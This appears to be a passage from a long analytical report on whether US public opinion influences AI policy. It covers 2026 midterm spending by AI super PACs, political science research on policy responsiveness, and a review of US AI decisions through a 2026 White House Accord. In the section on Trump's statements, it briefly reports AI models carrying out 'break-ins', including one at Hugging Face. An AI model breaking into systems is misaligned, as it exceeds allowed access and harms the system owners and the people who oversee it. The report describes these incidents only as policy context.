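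| Nebraska, Senate | About $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) from Public First | Ricketts | 6.6 points |
| Florida's 25th district, House | About $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) from Leading the Future; $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) from Public First | Moskowitz | 5.1 points |
| Montana's 1st district, House | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) from Leading the Future | Sam Forstag (D) | 5.8 points |

In South Carolina, Andrews used the money against her opponent, whom she called "Data Center Darline". Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that this was the only competitive race Leading the Future had entered and that the pro-safety groups had "won big". The table supports neither claim well. Leading the Future also spent in Montana, where its candidate lost, and in Florida, where its candidate beat Public First's.

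A network can improve its record by backing candidates who would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) illustrates this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, on which the AI networks modelled themselves. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92%. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive ones, but about half its money went to losers. White found the same pattern in the AI groups' spending.

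A more basic problem with treating any of these results as a verdict on AI is that, as Curi found, the two networks' television and digital advertisements largely avoided the subject. If an advertisement attacks a candidate over something else, its success or failure isn't evidence of what viewers think about AI.

### A test in the middle of a landslide

Democrats took both houses of Congress. At least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed hands, and a Democrat won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932, according to Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*.

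Commentators disagreed about how much AI affected the 2026 US midterm results. Chow (2026), in Time's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thought anger over data centres had contributed to the Democrats' victories. Merchant named data centres, AI and technology oligarchs among the election's biggest losers. GZERO Media's *Three takeaways from the US midterm elections* (2026) attributed the result to living costs, the war in Iran and Trump's deportation policies. Hashim, writing in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, concluded that AI had decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures, though he still expected the result to bring stronger AI laws. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, likewise thought AI had decided few votes, but that the fight over data centres had reshaped policy in many battlegrounds.

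Some of these writers are answering different questions. Huddleston and Gardner (2026), in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, separate AI's role in the campaign from its role in voters' decisions and from the effect of the result on policy. AI was prominent in the campaign, but the polls suggest that it mattered much less in voters' decisions. Lange (2026) reports in *Nine things on US voters' minds ahead of midterm elections* that 48% of registered voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll on the eve of the election named the cost of living as their top issue. Time's reading could still be partly right, since some of those voters may have had data centres in mind when they thought about their electricity bills, but no poll has measured how many.

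Wins and losses can't show how much AI counts when people vote, because a national swing produces them whether or not anyone cares about AI. Suppose AI changes no votes and Democrats win eight in ten close races. A network that backs Republicans in eight of ten close races and Democrats in the other two can expect 3.2 winners (8 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8), while one with the opposite mix can expect 6.8. The second network's position on AI would seem more popular only because it backed more Democrats.

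Actual spending leaned this way. By Rouhandeh's count, groups that promote AI had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats. Groups sceptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. A Democratic landslide was therefore bound to make the sceptical groups look more successful.

Separating the effect of party from that of AI requires races where the two would push voters in opposite directions. The best example is Florida's 25th district, where the industry backed the Democrat, the pro-safety network backed the Republican, and the Democrat won. One race with a sitting congressman proves little, but Stan also notes that most Republicans backed by either network lost. Party seems to have mattered far more than what the candidates' backers wanted for AI.

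The advertisements don't allow much of a comparison either. Tech Oversight found its "tech accountability" messages in 86% of toss-up Senate races and in every toss-up race for governor, which left almost no similar races without the message for a fair test. Researchers could do better by comparing neighbouring districts, or by persuading a campaign to send its AI advertisements to randomly chosen voters.

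### Governors who moved before the vote

Counting votes may also miss voters' influence on politicians who fear losing. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Andrew Mamo, an adviser to Democratic campaigns, said in the Newsweek discussion that he took this as a sign of growing public resistance, although he had not seen either governor's private polling.

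Shapiro won and Abbott lost, so changing position was evidently neither necessary for defeat nor enough to prevent it. But if Mamo is right about their motives, voters had influenced what both men did before anyone voted. A reasonable fear that an issue might decide the election is enough to influence a governor, and in a close race even a fraction of a point is worth worrying about.

The industry's donors seem to have reached a similar conclusion. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the super PACs had stayed out of contested races because they realised how unpopular AI had become, and in October OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. This pressure came mainly from concerns about data centres and jobs. People can see a data centre from the road and find its cost on their bills, so they can blame a governor for it much more easily than for the way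 a company tests its models.

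## When does public opinion change policy?

Governors Greg Abbott and Josh Shapiro may have become less supportive of data centres because voters did, or because they independently came to share voters' worries. Political scientists distinguish such cases with two terms. Congruence is agreement between a policy and the majority's preference at one moment, whatever the cause. Responsiveness is a change in policy caused by a change in public opinion. Only responsiveness shows that voters have any control, since a government can agree with the majority by chance.

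*Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (Page and Shapiro, 1983) identified 357 cases in American polls from 1935 to 1979 in which the public's answer to a repeated question had shifted significantly, then checked how policy had changed by a year after the later poll. Policy moved in the same direction as opinion in 43% of cases and in the opposite direction in 22%, and in most of the rest it didn't change. When policy did change, it moved with opinion about two-thirds of the time, compared with the half expected by chance. Policy matched opinion more often for large, lasting shifts and for salient issues. Page and Shapiro also concluded that opinion affected policy more than policy affected opinion.

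But pollsters mostly repeat questions about subjects in the news, so the 357 cases leave out most of what governments decide, including nearly everything technical. They probably make public opinion look more powerful than it is.

### The public as a thermostat

A thermostat calls for heat while the room is colder than its setting, and stops when the room is warm enough. Christopher Wlezien's *The Public as Thermostat* (1995) proposed that voters treat policy in the same way. Soroka and Wlezien (2004), in *Degrees of Democracy*, express the idea in equations. P is the amount of policy people get, P* is the amount they would like, and R, the relative preference, is how much more they want:

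R = P* − P

The government then reacts to the previous year's R:

change in P = c + (b × S × last year's R) + other influences

S is the salience of the issue, from 0 to 1. The other influences include which party governs. If b is greater than zero, policy follows opinion. As P rises, R shrinks, so the public asks for less. This is a balancing loop like the ones in Leveson's diagrams of Walkerton, except that it works through the government rather than around it.

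Suppose the strictness of AI regulation runs from 0 to 100. The public wants 60, current policy is at 40, b is 0.25, and c and the other influences are zero. The table compares an issue that has everyone's attention (S = 1) with an obscure one (S = 0.2).

| Year | Policy, S = 1 | R, S = 1 | Policy, S = 0.2 | R, S = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 1 | 45 | 15 | 41 | 19 |
| 2 | 49 | 11 | 42 | 18 |
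| 3 | 52 | 8 | 43 | 17 |
| 4 | 54 | 6 | 44 | 16 |

After four years, the government has closed about two-thirds of the gap on the prominent issue and less than a fifth of it on the obscure one, although in both cases the government is responsive and the public wants the same thing.

The gap never closes if public opinion keeps moving, for example if people want regulation to be five points stricter each year because AI models are becoming more capable. On the prominent issue, policy moves five points a year only when the gap is 20 points (0.25 × 20 = 5). On the obscure issue, the gap would have to be 100 points, which is the whole scale.

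Pollsters rarely ask people how much policy they want, so researchers can't observe P* directly. Pollsters instead ask whether the government is doing too much, too little or about the right amount, and researchers subtract the share answering "too much" from the share answering "too little" to get net support for doing more. Soroka and Wlezien then estimate how net support changes with actual spending, after allowing for events that might shift P*. In their American data, which run from the 1970s to about 2000, a $10 billion rise in defence spending (about 3.3%) cut net support for more defence spending by 2.1 points. Net support also fell as spending rose on welfare, health, education, the environment and big cities, and in Britain it did the same for defence, health and education.

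Annenberg's question about AI regulation has the same form, and its summer survey put net support for more regulation at about 60 points. Under the thermostat model, that is strong public demand for more regulation, and it should fall once the government acts. If Congress passed a strict law and net support stayed at 60, either the public had not noticed the law or it now wanted more regulation than before.

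Most people don't read statutes, so they need another way to learn what the government has done. In the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left* (2022), Soroka and Wlezien say that television and newspaper coverage gives a good signal of where national policy is heading, and that the whole public picks it up, not just the best informed. They expect the signal to be weaker in federal countries, where several governments make policy on the same subject and people struggle to tell what "the government" is doing. In American AI policy, for example, states are passing laws while Congress argues over whether to stop them.

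*The Dynamics of Public Opinion* finds that opinion acts as a thermostat, shifting against the governing party's policies, on issues where the parties regularly take opposing sides. It doesn't do this on nonpartisan issues, because people don't expect a change of party to change policy and so have no reason to adjust their views. AI safety is still closer to a nonpartisan issue, so a change of party in Congress may have little effect on public demand for regulation until voters associate regulation with one party.

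### Responsive, and still wrong half the time

Lax and Phillips (2012), in *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, asked how often state policy matches what the majority wants. They estimated support in every state for 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, health care and education. National polls have too few respondents in small states to measure this directly, so Lax and Phillips estimated how each type of person in each state would answer and weighted the types by their share of the state's population.

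Researchers found that policy was highly responsive to opinion but matched the majority view only about half the time, as often as a coin toss would on yes-or-no questions.

These findings are compatible, although they seem to conflict. For example, support for a law might range from 51% to 78% across ten states, in steps of three points, with each state passing the law only if support reaches 66%. States where the law is more popular are then more likely to have it, so policy responds to opinion. But five of the ten states don't have a law that most of their people want, because a bare majority isn't enough to pass it.

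Lax and Phillips found that state policy matched majority opinion more often on salient issues. *Democratic deficit on salient issues* used newer data on seven health and immigration policies and found some improvement. States were more likely to bring a policy into line with opinion when the majority was large. But Matsusaka's *Popular Control of Public Policy* found that even on ten high-profile issues, states had chosen the majority's policy only 59% of the time, nine percentage points better than random choice.

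Individual legislators do somewhat better. Some states let citizens force a referendum on a law the legislature has just passed, so researchers can compare a legislator's vote with the district's vote on the same text. This avoids the problem of people giving pollsters opinions they don't really have. In a draft covering 4,094 votes on 32 laws, Matsusaka (2024) found that legislators had sided with their district's majority 66% of the time. The data include only laws that someone challenged, so the figure may be higher for ordinary votes. The data also leave out bills that never reached a vote, and legislatures usually disappoint a majority that wants something new by not voting on it.

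### Whose opinion?

Even when policy follows public opinion, it may follow the opinion of people with money. *Affluence and Influence* (Gilens 2012) used poll questions on well over a thousand proposed policy changes to estimate support among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income, then checked whether the federal government adopted each change within four years. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page 2014) added the positions of 43 interest groups. It covered 1,779 proposals from 1981 to 2002 and concluded that average citizens had almost no independent influence, while affluent people and organised groups, especially business groups, had a great deal. Proposals that one in five affluent people supported were adopted about 18% of the time, compared with about 45% for those that four in five supported.

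Newspapers and television reported this as proof that America was an oligarchy. Omar Bashir replied in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015) that the statistical model tended to miss the influence of average citizens even in simulated data where that influence was strong. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of middle-income and affluent Americans disagreed with each other on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. The affluent got their way on 53% of those and the middle on 47%.

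Peter Enns made a different objection in *Reconsidering the Middle*, which is that two groups can support proposals at different levels and still rank them in the same order. Suppose 70% of middle-income people and 58% of the affluent want AI models tested before release, while 50% and 38% want developers to be licensed. A government that listened only to the affluent would still take up testing first, as middle-income people want.

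*How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns 2026) identifies a flaw in the usual test for unequal influence. Gilens had looked only at proposals on which the groups differed by more than ten points, because when groups agree, we can't tell which one the government is following. But this mixes two kinds of proposal with different chances of passing. The invented figures below show what can go wrong.

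| Proposal | Support among the poor | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| The affluent like it more than the poor do | 30% | 40% |
| The affluent like it more than the poor do | 50% | 50% |
| The affluent like it less than the poor do | 50% | 20% |
| The affluent like it less than the poor do | 70% | 30% |

Within each kind of proposal, 20 more points of support from the poor raise the chance of passing by ten points. When all four rows are combined, the pattern reverses, and a proposal with 30% support passes more often than one with 70%. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. In the real data, the estimated influence was 0.02 for the poor and 0.46 for the affluent. When Enns allowed for the two kinds of proposal, the estimates became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent.

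This result doesn't prove that the government listens to the poor. When Enns simulated a government that followed only the affluent, the corrected method still showed the poor having influence. The preferences of middle-income and affluent people correlate at 0.94, so these data can't show which group officials were following. The correction also doesn't explain why proposals that the affluent like more are adopted more often. That pattern could itself be unequal influence, though Enns considers the evidence inconclusive.

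Enns, a political scientist at Cornell and at the polling company Verasight, therefore treated the public as one group and compared it with organised interests. On a common scale, the public's influence was 3.11, business groups' was 2.37 and mass-membership groups' was 1.11. The gap between the public and business was within the margin of error. So both seem to matter, and when a large majority supports an AI bill that the industry opposes, the two sides have roughly similar influence.

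Nobody in this debate has data on the very rich. Enns points out that a family at the 90th percentile earned just over $155,000 in 2022, about what two teachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn together. The investors who gave tens of millions of dollars to Leading the Future are far richer, and Gilens's data don't cover them.

### Quiet politics

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) offers a reason why business wins on some issues and loses on others. Culpepper studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Company managers cared intensely about these rules, but hardly any voters did. Managers generally got the rules they wanted, whichever party governed, and Culpepper argues that their expertise mattered more than campaign money. Ministers who knew little about takeovers let managers sit on the working groups that drafted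 the rules, and journalists relied on the same managers to explain the stakes.

Business's advantage on technical subjects shrinks when the public starts to pay attention. Executive pay is no simpler than takeover law, but it angers people, so politicians gain more by opposing managers than by deferring to them. Culpepper's argument therefore depends on both the complexity of a subject and the public's inattention to it.

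The public pays more attention to some parts of AI policy than to others. Anyone can form a view on whether companies should have to test their models, but a few lawyers and engineers will settle how much internal use counts as "extensive", a term that both California's and New York's laws leave undefined. Public attention also tends to peak when a legislature votes and fade before an agency writes the detailed rules, so a company that loses the vote may still get the definitions it wants.

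### Would voters punish a politician who ignored them?

Politicians fear public attention only if they think it could lose them votes. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels doubt that elections work this way. They argue that most people vote out of loyalty to a party or social group and often adopt its positions afterwards, so what looks like public demand may have started with party leaders. Voters who do judge a government's record give too much weight to the last few months before the election and punish the government for things it couldn't have prevented. Their best-known example is a series of shark attacks off New Jersey in 1916, which they say reduced Woodrow Wilson's vote share in the beach counties by about three percentage points that November.

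The claim that shark attacks affect elections has not held up well. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall examined fatal attacks across American history in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (2018) and found little sign of a general effect. The argument about party loyalty is harder to dismiss and matters more here. If AI regulation becomes a party issue, some of the majority who now support it may follow their party's leaders and drop their support, and officials who waited would have been right to ignore the polls.

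Wlezien's *On Policy Responsiveness* also raises the possibility that people care less about what governments decide than about how things turn out. Such voters can punish a government for a recession but would find it much harder to reward one for an AI accident that didn't happen.

### What politicians think voters want

Officials who want to follow public opinion also have to know what it is. *In a democracy, the people are supposed to get what they want* puts this knowledge first among the things representatives need to respond to the public, ahead of a strong enough incentive and the practical ability to act.

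Politicians often misjudge what voters want. In 2012 and 2014, David Broockman and Christopher Skovron asked 3,765 state-level politicians to estimate their constituents' support for policies on nine issues, none of them AI. Broockman and Skovron report in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018) that politicians of both parties thought voters were much more conservative than they were, and that Republicans were furthest off. A likely reason is that conservative citizens had been contacting legislators more. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes found similar errors among senior congressional staff. Staff who had more contact with business groups than with mass-membership groups made larger errors.

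If the same errors extend to AI, a legislator might hear mostly from companies and assume that voters in the district want light regulation. Two groups of researchers have tried to correct such errors by telling legislators what voters think.

In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about a spending proposal before the state legislature. They sent half of the 70 members of the state's House, chosen at random, the results for their own districts. *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011) reports that the members who got the results were much more likely to vote with their constituents. Because of the random assignment, this study is as close as the field has come to showing that public opinion affects how legislators vote, although it covers one proposal in one chamber.

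Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter invited 2,346 legislators to use an online dashboard of public opinion in their districts. Only 11% opened it, despite repeated reminders, and those who did were no better at estimating what their constituents wanted (*Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, 2021).

The experiments measured different things, so they don't directly contradict each other. New Mexico's legislators received one number about a vote they were about to cast, while the legislators in Kalla and Porter's experiment had to look for information on a range of issues, with no particular decision in view. If timing explains the difference, a district poll just before a committee vote would do more for AI legislation than another national survey showing that 80% of Americans are worried.

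### Officials and AI, before it became an election issue

Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed more than 7,000 state legislators to offer resources on AI policy. Some emails led with expert information and others with a story about a person whom AI had affected. Both kinds drew more interest than a plain message, by about the same amount (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, 2023). Expertise may therefore help less in getting legislators' attention than in drafting rules. However, Schiff and Schiff measured clicks and sign-ups, which don't commit a legislator to vote for anything.

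*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected county, city and township officials, one in spring 2022 and one a year later, each with about 500 respondents. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and public awareness of AI rose in the same months. Local officials may have been following their voters, but it is at least as likely that both were reacting to ChatGPT. Soroka and Wlezien give the same warning about their own equations, which can show that policy changed after opinion did but can't rule out that something else changed both.

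In the same surveys, 52% of officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt well enough informed. Culpepper would expect officials like these to rely on whoever offers to explain the subject. Many have probably learned a lot since 2023. Local officials don't regulate frontier models, but some decide whether to permit a data centre.

### Conditions to check against AI decisions

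These findings suggest conditions under which public opinion is likely to change AI policy. Each is listed below with a fact that an observer could check about a particular decision.

| Public opinion should count for more when | What to look for |
|---|---|
| a large majority has held the same view for some time | the same poll question, repeated before the decision, with support well above 60% |
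| people are paying attention when officials decide | news coverage in the weeks before, and not just after an earlier scandal |
| people can understand the choice itself | whether a pollster could put it in one sentence without leaving out what the two sides are fighting over |
| business is divided, absent or on the majority's side | lobbying records, testimony and campaign spending |
| the officials know what their own voters want | district polls, letters and calls, and who sent them |
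| few people can block the change | how many chambers, officials and courts must agree |

Policy is responsive to public opinion only if the opinion came first and led officials to do something they otherwise wouldn't have done. The best evidence would be a politician who reversed position after voters' views became clear, or two similar states that acted differently because voters in one were paying attention. If a government was going to regulate AI anyway, popular rules are merely congruent with public opinion.

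Judging whether public opinion changes policy requires a baseline, because governments mostly leave things as they are. In Gilens and Page's data, changes that a narrow majority of the public favoured happened about 30% of the time within four years, and changes with 80% support happened about 43% of the time. Mandatory AI standards have roughly 80% support, so if Congress failed to pass them by 2030, that would match what has usually happened to popular proposals.

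## Have US government decisions on AI followed public opinion?

Between September 2024 and December 2026, American officials made several well-publicised decisions about regulating AI. Checking whether these decisions matched public opinion (congruence) is fairly easy, because pollsters asked about regulation throughout. Showing that public opinion influenced them (responsiveness) is harder, because a governor who signs a popular bill rarely explains what would have happened if it had been unpopular. Public opinion probably matters less in the many decisions that did not make the news.

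Public opinion barely moved in this period. Center for AI Policy's *When Polling Is Ahead of Politicians* (2024) cites a survey in which 67% of Americans thought AI regulation was necessary and 30% thought existing safeguards were sufficient. In January 2025, 73% supported mandatory safety measures with a government board approving models before release, and 7% preferred no regulation, according to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*. The AI Policy Institute, which ran that poll, found 78% to 8% support in June 2026 for standards without the approval board. Such a steady majority may influence officials over time, but it can't on its own explain why officials changed course in a particular month.

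Republican support for a legally established federal body to test AI models may have grown. In January 2025, 48% of Republicans wanted Congress to give the US AI Safety Institute, which did this testing, a basis in law. In June 2026, 66% supported authorising a federal AI testing office. Part of that rise could be due to the different names, since the Biden administration had created the Safety Institute.

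### California and New York

SB 1047, a California bill by the state senator Scott Wiener, would have made developers of the most expensive models write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut their models down. The AI Policy Institute polled Californians three times in summer 2024 and found that between 59% and 70% supported the bill. A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, a business group, used a question that stressed fines on small startups and found 28% in favour and 46% against. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democrats in Congress opposed the bill, while Elon Musk and many Hollywood actors supported it.

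Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, going against public opinion as measured by most polls. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how they were used, and could give the public a false sense of security. These are serious objections, but nobody outside his office can tell how much they influenced his decision compared with the companies' lobbying.

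A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It does not require outside audits or the ability to shut a model down. Much of it followed the advice of experts Newsom had appointed after the veto, and Anthropic endorsed it. The polls give no sign that Californians changed their minds in that year, but the new bill left out the strictest parts of the vetoed one and faced much less opposition.

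New York's RAISE Act took a similar path in less time. Legislators passed it by large majorities in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after getting them to agree to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The companies got these concessions in the six months after the public vote, when few people were watching, as Culpepper's work on quiet politics would predict.

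### The fight over state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove that provision.

The Senate was less united than that margin suggests. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed and he was going to lose. Most large technology companies wanted the moratorium, although Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued against it in the press. Seventeen Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and many child-safety groups opposed it. The vote was the industry's clearest defeat among all these decisions. But governors and attorneys general had their own powers to defend, so they might have fought just as hard if voters had been indifferent.

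Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn to pass it through the annual defence bill and failed. In an executive order in December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the order depends on judges blocking the laws or on states giving them up for fear of being sued or losing money.

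Few voters in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey wanted to bar states from regulating AI. The share was highest among Republicans, at 20%. Half of all voters would let states act only until Congress does, which leaves room for a compromise. *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Mollenkamp and Behrmann, 2026) describes a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would make large developers publish their safety frameworks and would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. Whether the bill matches majority opinion depends on whether voters consider its federal rules strong enough to replace the state ones, and no pollster seems to have asked them.

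### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The companies promised internal safety controls, teams to oversee them, outside evaluation, and review by an independent committee of each company's board. Trump called the pact "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism for enforcing it.

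The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published those listed in The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026). By the end of the year, each company is to form a safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to complete any work.

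In a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. Support for required review was lowest among voters under 35, at 50%. The accord is voluntary, which is the option 22% preferred. It also falls short of the government review of models before release that voters were asked about, because its auditors will work for the companies and check the companies' controls.

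On the same day, the Senate declined to consider a bill that was much closer to what the majority wanted. The bill, from Virginia Democrat Mark Warner, proposed an AI Safety Board with enforceable standards and access to new models at least 45 days before release. Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, and Cruz objected (Bennett and Mollenkamp, 2026, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*). One objection is enough to block such a request, so the other senators didn't have to vote, and no roll call shows voters where they stood.

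Still, people who want compulsory review would presumably prefer voluntary audits to none. The accord moved policy slightly closer to majority opinion, but most of the gap between them remained.

### How the decisions compare

| Decision | Did it match majority opinion? | Did opinion cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Veto of SB 1047, September 2024 | No, by most polls | No sign of it |
| Senate vote against the moratorium, July 2025 | Yes | Possibly, but state officials had their own reasons |
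| SB 53, September 2025 | Partly: the rules are compulsory but mild | Weak evidence: the bill changed more than opinion did |
| Trump's order against state AI laws, December 2025 | No | No |
| RAISE Act, December 2025 | Partly, and less after the amendments | Weak evidence: legislators passed a strong bill, then agreed to soften it |
| No preemption law by December 2026 | Yes, so far | Unclear: Congress has passed little on AI of any kind |
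| White House Accord, September 2026 | Partly on content, no on its voluntary form | Some, through fear of the midterms, but other causes fit the timing better |

Officials did roughly what most people wanted in two of the seven cases, both times by leaving existing policy unchanged. When they adopted a new policy that people wanted, it was weaker than what people had asked for. Seven hand-picked cases can't show how often officials follow public opinion, but the pattern resembles what Matsusaka and others found in much larger samples, where governments went against the majority mainly by not acting.

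### What moved Trump?

Trump's statements on AI risk in autumn 2026 give a better view of causes than the decisions do, because they changed within days.

| Date | What had just happened | What Trump said or did |
|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Amodei had called for slower AI development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had agreed | Rejected a slowdown but accepted some guardrails |
| 14 September | Democrats and technology executives were pressing for oversight | Called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" |
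| 29 September | Companies had disclosed more break-ins by their models | Signed the accord and praised the companies' "self-policing" |
| 4 October | A summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, had ended without a joint safety effort | Announced a Super Intelligence Force to handle AI policy |
| 8 November | Republicans had lost both houses of Congress | Said "I don't mind guardrails" |
| 19 November | Democrats were preparing to take over Congress | Told foreign leaders that he opposed any robust regulation |

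Trump's November remark about guardrails may not have been a response to the election, despite its timing. NPR's *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (2026) reported much the same position on 13 September, seven weeks before the vote, and he dropped it the next day. His openness to working with Democrats on safeguards was new in November, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026), but a president who has just lost Congress has to deal with the other party on everything, whatever voters think about AI. By 19 November, when Bloomberg reported his speech to foreign leaders, he was opposing strict rules again.

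Public opinion would have taken at least 20 months to produce the accord, which suggests it wasn't the main cause. But the election was only five weeks away, and Republicans had reason to worry. *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (Boak, 2026) noted that AI had become a political liability. Although a second-term president can't run again, he may still want his party to keep control of Congress.

Incidents explain why the White House had to respond at all, but they alone did not change Trump's mind. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as the US government's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, but Trump was still calling the danger a conspiracy in mid-September.

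Pressure from technology executives fits the timing best. Three-quarters of the public had favoured safety mandates since January 2025, but a few executives got a quicker response. Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September. Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, spoke to the Democrat Amy Klobuchar that same night about a path forward for their AI bill. By Tuesday the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, had told reporters that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House, and the accord followed two weeks later.

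That account has two weaknesses. First, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had drawn enormous public attention to AI risk in the same week, so politicians may have been reacting to that attention rather than to the executives. Second, the executives were asking for government oversight, which the accord does not provide. Amodei called it only "a start". Its terms suited Trump's adviser David Sacks, who had dismissed the alarm as manufactured, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who considers the risks overblown. Executives seem to have put AI safety on Trump's agenda, but he then chose the mildest response available.

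*I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) offers a plausible explanation, which is that Trump sees the AI boom as his own achievement and as a race that America is winning against China. Foreign competition therefore pushed towards fewer rules. Calls from abroad for more rules had no effect, at least in public. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he turned down joint work despite progress at the summit with Xi.

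### Lobbying between elections

AI companies can reach officials between elections. Altman met Trump at the Republican convention in September and regularly talks to legislators of both parties, according to a person who spoke to Boak. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the most supportive of the companies involved in the Senate Commerce Committee's talks on an AI bill. Supporting a bill can be an effective way to weaken it, because a company in the talks can argue over every clause. A company may also support a bill sincerely, and outsiders can't tell which motive it has.

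Political scientists have found that lobbying money has less effect than most people would guess. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, followed 98 issues in Washington over four years and found that the side with more money did not reliably win. Policy stayed the same on about six issues in ten, so the side defending existing policy usually won. The federal government has almost no binding rules on frontier AI, so companies that want to keep it that way start with a large advantage before they spend anything.

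Karam Kang's *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016) estimated that lobbying spending changed a policy's chance of passing only very slightly, yet returned more than it cost. If a hypothetical testing law would cost a company $2 billion, cutting the law's chance of passing by one percentage point is worth $20 million to that company. No voter has nearly enough at stake in the same percentage point to spend a working week on it.

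Donating does seem to help people meet senior congressional officials. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a campaign group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of them donors. The group told a randomly chosen set of offices that the visitors had donated. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016) reports that senior officials in those offices were three to four times more likely to attend. The experiment did not measure whether donations affected votes.

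Pressure from citizens can also change how legislators vote. Daniel Bergan's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009) studied a New Hampshire campaign in which supporters of a smoke-free workplace bill emailed randomly selected state legislators. Those who received the emails were about 20 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. New Hampshire has one of the largest and worst-paid legislatures in the world, so a member of Congress with a full-time staff would probably notice the same emails much less.

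Research on AI lobbying consists mostly of interviews. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), asking how companies influence regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. The accord fits that description, since officials spent the autumn discussing how the companies should control themselves. But experts' impressions can't show how different the policy would have been without the companies' influence.

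### What the new Congress can do alone

Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. They will still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house, to pass any law that binds a company.

| Aim | What Congress can do alone | What needs the president's signature |
|---|---|---|
| Find out what companies and agencies know | Hold hearings, issue subpoenas, order studies by its own auditors | A permanent duty on companies to report to a federal agency |
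| Protect state AI laws | Refuse to pass any preemption bill | A law cancelling the order of December 2025 |
| Strengthen the accord | Question the companies and their auditors in public | Penalties for breaking it |
| Improve the agencies | Refuse to confirm appointees who won't promise action | New powers, and the money to use them |

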